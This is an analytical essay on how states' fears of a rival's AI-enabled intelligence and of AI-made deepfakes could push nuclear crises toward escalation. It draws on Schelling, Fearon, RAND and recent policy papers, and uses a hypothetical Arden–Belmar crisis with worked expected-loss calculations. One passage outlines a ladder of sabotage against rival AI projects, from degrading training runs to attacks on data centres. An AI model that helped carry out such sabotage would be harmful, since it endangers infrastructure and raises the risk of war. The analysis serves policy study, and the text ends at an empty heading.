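# How fear of being scooped or duped by an adversary's AI can drive military escalation

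## What the two fears are and how a crisis escalates

States use artificial intelligence (AI) both to find out what their adversaries are doing and to deceive them. In a crisis, a government may therefore fear that a rival has already used AI to learn something decisive, such as where the government's missiles are. It may also fear that its own evidence was fabricated by AI. Scholars of strategy disagree about how these fears affect a state on the edge of war.

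In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed neighbours, Arden and Belmar, are a week into a dispute over a strait, and both have put forces on alert. Late one night, Arden's president receives a forty-second video in which the commander of Belmar's missile forces appears to order a launch. The president also receives an intelligence report that Belmar's AI may have located most of Arden's mobile missile launchers by combining satellite images, intercepted messages and data stolen from a railway network. Arden keeps these launchers moving so that nobody can target them. The president's advisers cannot vouch for either the video or the report.

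The intelligence report raises the fear of being scooped, a state's fear that a rival has used AI to gain decisive knowledge first, such as the location of forces, secret plans or the content of coded messages. This fear stems from AI-enabled intelligence, the use of AI to collect, combine or interpret information about an adversary. The video raises the fear of being duped, a state's fear that a rival or a third party has used AI to fabricate or alter the reports, images, voices or data the state relies on. Images, video, audio and text fabricated or altered with AI are called synthetic media, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event.

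Arden's options differ because the fear of being scooped is about what Belmar knows, while the fear of being duped is about what Arden itself can believe. It can move its launchers tonight without knowing whether the intelligence report is right. With the video, it can only look for more evidence, which may be just as doubtful. The two fears also overlap, because Belmar might have planted the report to frighten Arden into concessions. And if the video is genuine, Belmar can still disown it as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

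### Three kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because only one side has to consider the threshold significant, the other can cross it without knowing it exists.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends to intensify a conflict, as when the United States bombed North Vietnam in stages from 1965 to show that worse would follow. It is inadvertent when a state intends the act but does not realize that the other side will see it as escalation, as when United Nations forces pushed into North Korea in late 1950 and brought China into the war. It is accidental when the leadership never intended the act, as when German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940,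 provoking a raid on Berlin that helped bring on the Blitz.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not from escalating without realizing it. To avoid that, the government needs to learn where its rival's thresholds lie. RAND adds that the remedies can conflict, because the readiness that deters an enemy also raises the risk of accidents.

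Both fears can lead to steps that nobody intended as escalation. If Arden scatters its launchers because it fears that Belmar has found them, and Belmar mistakes the movement for launch preparations, the escalation is inadvertent. Belmar's search for the launchers can also cause inadvertent escalation. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists provocation among its paths to escalation because newer surveillance systems may have to enter an adversary's territory or networks to gather information. Firing in response to a forged video is harder to classify. Arden would have chosen to fire, but RAND observes that deliberate escalation over a false report of attack resembles an accident in some ways.

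### Reasons to strike first

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike forces, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers, that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacks meant to destroy or disable those forces or their command are called counterforce. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) that a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by going first. On that reasoning, the size of an arsenal means little by itself, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

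Strategists use the term crisis stability when neither side in a crisis has an incentive to strike first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the broader term strategic stability for much the same condition. He notes that war can still happen, but only if one side deliberately decides to fight over a core interest, not because it fears the other will strike first.

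A state strikes preemptively when an enemy attack seems imminent, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. If Arden fires tonight because of the video, the strike is preemptive. If it attacks next month because Belmar's AI will be able to track every launcher within a year, it is waging preventive war. Preemption requires only the belief that an attack is imminent, so a forged launch order could trigger a preemptive strike against an enemy that was planning nothing.

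Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal*, explains that international law allows a state to strike first only when the other side has readied its forces for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. A state may not strike just because it expects a war and sees an advantage in going first, since a rule that permitted this would itself give states a reason to do so. Preventive war, aimed at a more distant threat, "remains highly contested", according to IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense*.

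Governments stretch the word "imminent". After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the threat from Iran imminent, arguing that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would then hit American bases. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines that claim, which is a forecast of how one state would respond to another's attack. The debate about AI draws on two theories, and the older one is about forecasts of this kind.

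### Schelling on fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, began with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to, which gives him a reason to fire. Schelling asked whether this spiral could trap two people who calculate correctly, and found that the answer was less simple than the story suggests.

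In a simple model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack *h*, being the victim of one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose there is a known chance *P* that the opponent will attack through irrationality or error when it should not. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, the danger has to reach one in two before a rational player attacks; if *h* is 0.9, one in ten is enough. Both players attack if this basic danger already justifies an attack for at least one of them. Otherwise, further rounds of guessing what the other thinks give neither player a reason to attack, so the fear does not build up gradually.

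The spiral returns once Schelling allows for imperfect warning. A warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and with a given technology, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid has reason to demand less proof before it reacts. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to demand less proof too. In a made-up example, if each side responds to any rise in the other's likelihood of attack with a rise half as large, an initial increase of one percentage point in one side's likelihood settles at about 1.3 points. If each response is larger than the rise that prompted it, the likelihoods never settle.

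*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) reports an objection from the political scientist Robert Powell, who argues that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to coordinate on it if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk. That seems right, but it assumes that each side can believe what it hears, and fear of being duped undermines that assumption. Schelling also mentions in a footnote that a mischievous third party might start a war between two suspicious states through an act whose author is unclear.

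### Fearon on what states cannot tell each other

Fearon himself asked why states fight at all, given that war harms both sides. Suppose Arden would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would leave each side worse off by a tenth of the value of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.5 to Arden and 0.3 to Belmar, so both would do better with any settlement that gives Arden between 0.5 and 0.7. To explain war, we have to explain why the two sides fail to reach such a settlement.

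Fearon's main answer is private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not. They have reasons to exaggerate, to get better terms, and to conceal, to protect their plans. Rivals therefore tend to discount what they say, even when it is true. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning; their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

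The 1904 war between Japan and Russia comes closer to the fear of being scooped. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The estimates differed partly because Japanese intelligence knew far more about Russian weaknesses in the region than the Russians supposed. Japan could not correct this mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a claim without evidence, and the evidence would have given away Japan's plan. A state whose AI has found its rival's missiles is in the same position, because proving it would show the rival which missiles to move. If Arden asked whether Belmar had found its missiles, Belmar would have reason to say yes while bargaining and no while preparing to strike, so Arden could learn nothing from either answer.

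Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to the race for superintelligent AI and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous of the two.

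Neither mechanism predicts particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, we should expect AI at most to change the odds of war.

### What AI adds

Secret intelligence and forgery are old, but AI changes their scale, speed and price. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, describes how Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence and direct long-range strikes on Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection "cheap and accessible" and also flood the information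 environment with disinformation and noise. AI therefore adds to both the fear of being scooped and the fear of being duped, and the two are likely to grow together.

Fake news reports are now easy enough to make that they can be used during a crisis. During the dispute over Greenland, AI-made videos carrying the branding of trusted news outlets reported a conflict that was not happening. *Spies Adopt AI, But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability* describes the campaign as attributed to Russia and cites an estimate by the security firm SecAlliance that 3.03 million people saw it. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, point out that the standard theories of conflict, including Fearon's, treat credible information as central, and that digital falsehoods erode it. Their evidence mostly concerns citizens, though, and they say the effects on political elites are less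 clear.

The remaining difference is that nobody can count an AI capability. Schelling could work out how many missiles an attacker needs. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. To leave the defender with fewer than 100 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 if the defender starts with 200, and more than 800 if the defender starts with 400. Inspectors can check such numbers, and a rival would have to build a great deal of hardware to shift the balance. Better software for finding mobile launchers could have a similar effect without adding any hardware for inspectors to see. Schelling described a smaller version of this problem in warning systems. Two states might agree to require more evidence of an attack before responding, but neither could observe how much the other would actually require in an emergency.

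A state's response to a danger it cannot measure may itself be dangerous. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a set of essays in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that AI-enabled surveillance combined with fast, precise weapons could put even mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. A government that believed this might plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. It might also adopt predelegation, giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions in case an attack disabled its nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. The introduction also acknowledges that AI could calm a crisis by helping leaders distinguish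 real signals from noise. Horowitz thinks there is only "nascent evidence, at best", on how militaries will build AI into their nuclear systems.

### Three views

Three views have formed on this thin evidence. The first is that fear of a rival's AI-enabled intelligence pushes states to act early, before they lose their forces or their secrets. The second is that fear of deception makes crises harder to control, because leaders can no longer trust warnings, reassurances or each other's messages. The third is that uncertainty restrains leaders, and the greater danger is unwarranted confidence in what one knows or can do, which leads a state to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Their proponents disagree about whether AI can find what a state has hidden, and whether that state would ever learn of it. They also disagree about whether a leader who distrusts the evidence will shoot sooner or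 wait. Horowitz considers it plausible that the added risks of AI will make decision-makers more cautious. Finally, they disagree about whether deception leaves its victims in doubt, as the second view holds. The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory* argues that the danger is manipulated material that agrees with what analysts already believe and so makes them surer of it.

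## The view that fear of a rival's AI-enabled intelligence pushes states to act first

RAND developed the current form of the idea that AI-enabled intelligence could frighten a state into striking first. In May and June 2017 it held three workshops, with 15 to 19 participants each, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew on those discussions in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* to argue that a rival's perception of an AI system matters at least as much as what the system can do. Their main example was software for tracking and targeting mobile missile launchers, which "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

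Some workshop participants doubted that such software would work against an enemy who tried to fool it. The argument does not depend on whether it would, because a government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed feels the same pressure to act first as one that is right. The software's owner also does not have to be planning an attack, because its rival cannot be sure that it isn't.

A state with AI-enabled intelligence even has a reason to let its rival's fear grow. Geist and Lohn point out that a rival that doubts its ability to retaliate may give way in a crisis, so the state can win concessions without firing. Conventional missiles make the threat more believable, since few leaders would expect an opponent to open with nuclear ones. But the threatened state might instead use its weapons before it lost them, retaliate after a failed disarming strike, or fire by accident. Geist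 said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities "might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate".

Software alone would probably not be enough to destroy mobile launchers, according to RAND's model of such an attack. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, the attacker needs three large Trident warheads or five smaller ones for each launcher. If it fires nuclear cruise missiles from close by, one or two are enough. The attacker therefore has to bring weapons near its targets, and its chance to use them may last only minutes. Geist and Lohn expect a state that saw such forces gathering around its borders to conclude that it must use its missiles or lose them. Although Arden cannot inspect Belmar's software, it can look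 for the missiles that Belmar would need alongside it.

### Who holds the view now

More recent versions of this view still emphasize what states believe. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors it would need to disarm a nuclear rival. He expects the danger to arise well before anyone builds these systems, because major powers will have reasons to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning if they "come to believe" that AI may weaken their deterrents.

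Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike "might make states quick on the trigger in a crisis". *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), extends the argument to AI in conventional forces. Many states run conventional and nuclear operations through the same satellites, command posts and missile systems, so AI that seems to make a conventional attack more effective can also look like a threat to nuclear forces.

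Geist has since argued that AI may help deception more than detection. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", keeping forces hidden and allowing nuclear deterrence to hold. If Geist is right, the fear of exposure is often mistaken. But the 2018 argument was that even a mistaken fear can do harm, and it still applies unless governments come to share Geist's confidence.

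### From suspicion to action

A state can suspect that its forces are exposed without any sign that its rival has been looking for them. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own forces. A rival's silence is not reassuring either, because a country with a decisive breakthrough would try to keep it secret, as Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper.

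Planners may also feel they cannot wait for proof. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century, and the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed. This thought experiment is not evidence that anyone will find the submarines, but it explains why a navy that buys ships to last for decades might worry about a capability nobody has demonstrated.

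A suspicious state loses confidence in its ability to retaliate when it doubts that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike and get past the enemy's defences. Suppose Arden has 50 launchers with one missile each, and Belmar's defences can stop ten missiles. If Belmar can destroy 40 launchers, it can stop the ten missiles that remain, so Arden's retaliation fails even though a fifth of its force has survived. Pimpale notes that the better an attacker's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be. According to Geist and Lohn, AI only has to cast doubt on retaliation "at some level of conflict" to undermine stability.

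Arden could build more launchers, but that takes years. In a crisis it can strike early, raise its alert level and disperse its forces, or adopt riskier rules for using them.

SIPRI observes that a preemptive strike on the opponent's nuclear forces may look like the best available option. Arden could also try something smaller. Participants at RAND's third workshop suggested defeating an AI tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications network. Arden might regard such an attack as a way to hide its launchers again, but Belmar would see its satellites fail in the middle of a crisis, and it might also rely on those satellites to warn it of nuclear attack. SIPRI describes a similar case in which a state uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

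Raising the alert and dispersing its mobile launchers is Arden's most natural response and probably the least aggressive in intent. But Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. Sending them into the field is therefore a marked change, and a state would do it whether it meant to survive an attack or to launch one. If Belmar has even considered a disarming strike, it has another reason for alarm, because the launchers are easiest to hit before they leave. The surveillance that frightened Arden into moving them also makes Belmar more likely to notice the move, perhaps within minutes.

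If Arden expects to lose its launchers or its leaders in the opening minutes of a war, it can adopt a riskier posture by preparing to launch on warning, authorizing commanders in advance to launch, or automating part of the process. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes automated retaliation as a way for states to ensure they can answer a first strike that cripples their command systems. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders who feared such a strike considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand". According to Geist and Lohn, they seem to have chosen a version called Perimetr, which would automatically pass launch authority to field commanders but leave the decision to a human.

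Geist and Lohn see a more recent example in Russia's Sarmat, a large, silo-based missile with several warheads. Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles, but its leaders now seem to worry that the United States could find them. They also seem to be preparing to launch during an attack rather than after it.

These postures alarm a rival because the features that make retaliation quick are also useful in a first strike. A missile like Sarmat can destroy many targets at once, and an enemy can easily destroy it in its silo, so both sides have a reason to go first. A force that can launch within minutes of a warning can launch as quickly without one. If Arden predelegates launch authority, Belmar can no longer assume that a promise from Arden's president binds everyone able to fire. A rival can also misread a weapon meant only for retaliation. Geist and Lohn write that Russia probably conceived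 its nuclear-armed underwater drone Status-6, later called Poseidon, as a last resort after an American attack, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

The Russian and Soviet cases are good evidence that states change their postures when they fear for their deterrent, but weaker evidence about AI. The United States did try to use AI against Soviet mobile missiles in the late 1980s, in a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which sought to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for bombers. But the AI of the time could not do such tasks, and Soviet leaders had plenty of other reasons to fear a first strike. Horowitz links deterrence to AI more directly, judging that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to integrate AI in dangerous ways. If so, a state that fears its rival's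 AI may respond by relying more on AI for its own defence.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how a state's belief about whether its launchers have been found changes its decision. Suppose Arden loses 80 if it strikes first. If it waits, it loses nothing unless Belmar attacks. If Belmar does attack, Arden loses 90 if its launchers are hidden and 200 if Belmar has found them. Let *q* be Arden's estimate of the probability that Belmar has found them, and *p* its estimate of the probability that Belmar will attack.

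The expected loss from waiting is then *p* × [90(1 − *q*) + 200*q*], or *p*(90 + 110*q*). Striking first has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds 80/(90 + 110*q*).

| Arden's belief that Belmar has found its launchers (*q*) | Expected loss if Belmar attacks | Chance of attack above which striking first is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 145 | 55% |
| 1 | 200 | 40% |

Only Arden's belief changes from row to row. Belmar's weapons and intentions can be the same throughout, and Belmar may have found nothing. If Arden puts the chance of an attack at 50%, it does better to wait when *q* is below about 64% and to strike when *q* is higher. An intelligence report that raised the president's estimate of *q* from 60% to 70% would be enough to make striking the better choice.

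With the same numbers, Arden does better to wait if it thinks the chance of attack is below 40%, even when it is certain that Belmar has found every launcher. Fear of being scooped lowers the amount of other evidence a state needs to justify a strike, but does not justify one by itself. The danger therefore arises in crises, when an attack already seems possible.

In practice *p* and *q* would probably rise together, because a state that has found its enemy's missiles has more to gain from attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the attacker's side. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack. The attacker breaks even when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so *V* must be at least [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, raising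 π from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the required *V* from 120 to about 22. Arden can make this calculation from Belmar's position. If Arden comes to believe that Belmar can see its launchers, it should also think Belmar more likely to attack, and the two changes together could take Arden past the threshold when neither would alone.

Dispersal can remove the incentive to strike first or strengthen it, depending on how Belmar interprets the move. Suppose Arden is certain of exposure and puts the chance of attack at 50%. Its expected loss is 100 if it stays put and 80 if it strikes. If scattering its launchers adds a loss of 5 but reduces *q* to 0.2, Arden's expected loss falls to 61, and dispersal is clearly the best option. But if Belmar mistakes the movement for launch preparations and the chance of attack rises to 70%, the expected loss from dispersing rises to about 83, and striking again has the lowest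 expected loss.

The loss of 80 assigned to striking first is the most questionable assumption, because it depends on Arden's strike greatly weakening Belmar's reply. If Belmar's own forces are well hidden, Arden's loss from striking first might be 180. Striking first would then never be worthwhile while Arden's launchers were hidden. Even if they were certain to be exposed, it would be worthwhile only if Arden put the chance of attack above 90%. Among real states, the one that lags in AI is more likely to feel exposed and less able to disarm its rival. It therefore has strong reasons to disperse its forces or adopt launch on warning, and weaker reasons to strike first.

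Geist and Lohn also suggest that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already works. The calculation doesn't support this, because the pressure on Arden keeps rising until the system is certain to work. Their claim makes more sense if the two sides disagree about the system. Belmar might trust it too much and attempt a disarming strike that fails, leaving Arden with missiles to fire back. That would fit the workshop participants' shared view that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

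### Acting before a rival's AI matures

A state may also fear what its rival's AI will be able to find or do in a few years. The argument for preventive war usually concerns AI projects more than missile launchers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a case where only one state has superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest that this state might locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could get through, and so gain a "strategic monopoly" over the rest of the world. They warn that even an attempt at this could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes".

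They offer two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The cases show that fear of losing the chance to stop a rival can lead thoughtful people to consider preventive war, but that governments can feel this fear and still hold back.

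Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear could be made to keep the peace. They describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that makes a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The sabotage can escalate in steps:

- spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
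- covert interference, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical attacks on data centres or power plants;
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this standoff already exists, because spying on and sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy and protecting one is hard. Burying a data centre, for instance, could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. A state that understood this would see no point in racing for a monopoly. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, put data centres far from cities and open their projects to some inspection. They expect cyberattacks to be enough, without physical attacks.

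On this account, the fear of being scooped restrains the leader, who knows that others will act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also value attacks that leave few traces, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. A state whose training run fails for ordinary reasons might then blame a rival and retaliate for sabotage that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that rumours of a rival fortifying its data centres could be enough to set off the fear.

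Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that such deterrence can work. To deter a rival, a state has to specify what the rival must not do, which is hard when nobody can describe the future capability or name reliable signs that a rival is close to it. If everyone expects the capability to bring an enormous advantage, the threat of sabotage may not dissuade states from pursuing it. She also objects to the theory's assumptions that development is a clear line which a state has either crossed or not, and that a state which develops a powerful system will be able to put it to military use. She accepts that threats against power supplies, data centres and access to chips might influence a rival, but thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI than its development.

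Her objections seriously weaken the claim that mutual sabotage would be stable, but they are weaker evidence that states would not attempt it. Without a clear threshold, a government that cannot tell how close its rival is may wait, or it may act on a rumour. Her point about adoption is more reassuring, because if a rival needs years to turn a powerful model into working weapons, a state that learns of the model still has time to respond in other ways.

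Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the incentive for preventive war also depends on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best human experts in every field, would let its owner dominate everyone else. They find such a war most plausible when the state leading the race cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, which is Fearon's commitment problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds this belief into its model. Unlike a state in a nuclear standoff, the loser of the model's race to AGI cannot retaliate, so waiting offers no protection. This conclusion depends on the assumption of total dominance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would bring it.

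Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would go to war over a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the project. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States did run such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

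The first of those reasons is already weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he thinks the prize is real. The nuclear weapons on both sides remain the better reason for doubt, and they make covert sabotage more likely than open attack. Pimpale argues that even attacks on data centres would work only if they came early, because once the lead is large enough the leader will already have trained the AI that matters. But early in a project, a rival also has the least evidence for judging what it will achieve.

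## The view that fear of AI-made deception makes crises harder to control

Other analysts focus on the danger that AI-made forgeries will mislead leaders in a crisis. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, applies this concern to nuclear crises in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2026). Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let people with little expertise produce misleading material in enormous volumes, so more states and groups can try it. Besides lies, Lin worries about inflammatory posts, distractions and reports that are true but misleading. In a passage in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk* (2026), Lin writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more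 impact than traditional intelligence". It also gives analysts plausible false leads that they cannot safely ignore. The claim about impact is the boldest part of the argument and the hardest to test, because governments rarely disclose what persuaded them.

Some military officers share the concern. In August 2026, an American special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

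In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) looks at how the United States would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The president can order a launch, even a first strike, without consulting anyone. A land-based missile reaches its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. American and Russian forces are ready to launch on warning, which leaves a leader only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. In that time, officials would check satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. They would then choose what to report to their superiors and how to present it. A forger could therefore influence the decision without breaking into a warning system.

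Dumbacher also worries that AI software the government uses to interpret warning data could report an attack that isn't happening. People with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output. Engineers would have to train such software on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data, because there has been no nuclear attack since 1945. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American strike, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. An officer who had learned to trust the system might have passed the alarm on. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

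Many nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a human in control of any launch, but that does not solve this problem. Lin (2025) asks in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* what the promise would mean if an American president's only information came from screens driven by a chatbot.

### Three hypothetical crises

Lin illustrates the danger with three scenarios: Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). According to Drollette's *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (2026), AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed states use to show their intentions.

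In all three settings, a forger would have real military activity to misrepresent. Around Taiwan, false content could reach American officials through the news and social media they follow. Dumbacher suggests that a leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on American allies. If the United States then sent forces, China might see them as the start of an intervention.

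In a confrontation with North Korea, a forgery might do more harm in Pyongyang than in Washington. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute lists North Korea among the states that misperception could push towards escalation because they have weaker safeguards or fear for their survival. North Korea's leaders might believe forged footage of American strike preparations because they already expect an attack, and might disperse or fire their missiles to avoid losing them.

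A NATO exercise involves real troop movements, so a forger would only have to mislead Russia about their purpose. A fake order might convince Russian analysts that the exercise was cover for an attack. If Russia then raised its alert level, NATO would see the change without knowing why.

### Four ways deception can affect a decision

A fake can reach a leader directly, as the video did in Arden, bypassing the staff who would normally check it. The leader may also trust a convincing video over a written assessment. Dumbacher notes that President Trump views deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Time pressure makes such fakes more dangerous, because leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. American officials proposed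 many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis, but had time to discard them. A nuclear warning has traditionally left leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut that to less than ten.

A fake can also reach the leader through analysts or commercial data. Analysts use commercial satellite images and social media posts alongside secret sources, and a forger can plant fakes among the images or posts. Sylvia Mishra, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that deepfakes in classified data feeds could severely weaken leaders' ability to assess a situation. More people have a chance to catch a forgery that passes through analysts, but if they miss it, the leader receives it as official intelligence. An honest mistake can spread in the same way. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a chatbot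 misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026, and armed Americans were preparing to board before officials looked closely at the resulting report.

Even a fake that leaders don't believe can inflame the public. If a forged video of an atrocity spreads in Arden, the president may know it is false and still face demands for retaliation. In the February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, leaders on both sides used Twitter to rally support and, Mishra writes, felt compelled to manage public expectations. When the two countries fought again in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Showing that such material spreads is easier than showing that it makes governments escalate. Leaders can try to calm an angry public, or use its anger to justify what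 they already wanted to do.

Finally, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* illustrates this "liar's dividend" with Trump's baseless claim that Kamala Harris's campaign had posted AI-generated images of large crowds. In a crisis, the person who dismisses the evidence may sincerely believe it is fake. Arden's officials might disregard a true warning, or suspect that a genuine call from Belmar's president used a cloned voice. Fearon's point that two states can talk their way to peace if both prefer it is much weaker when neither can be sure who is speaking.

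Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War partly because they could communicate and had hours to make decisions. They expect synthetic media to undermine that communication, but say the damage depends partly on whether verification technology keeps pace.

### Catalytic war

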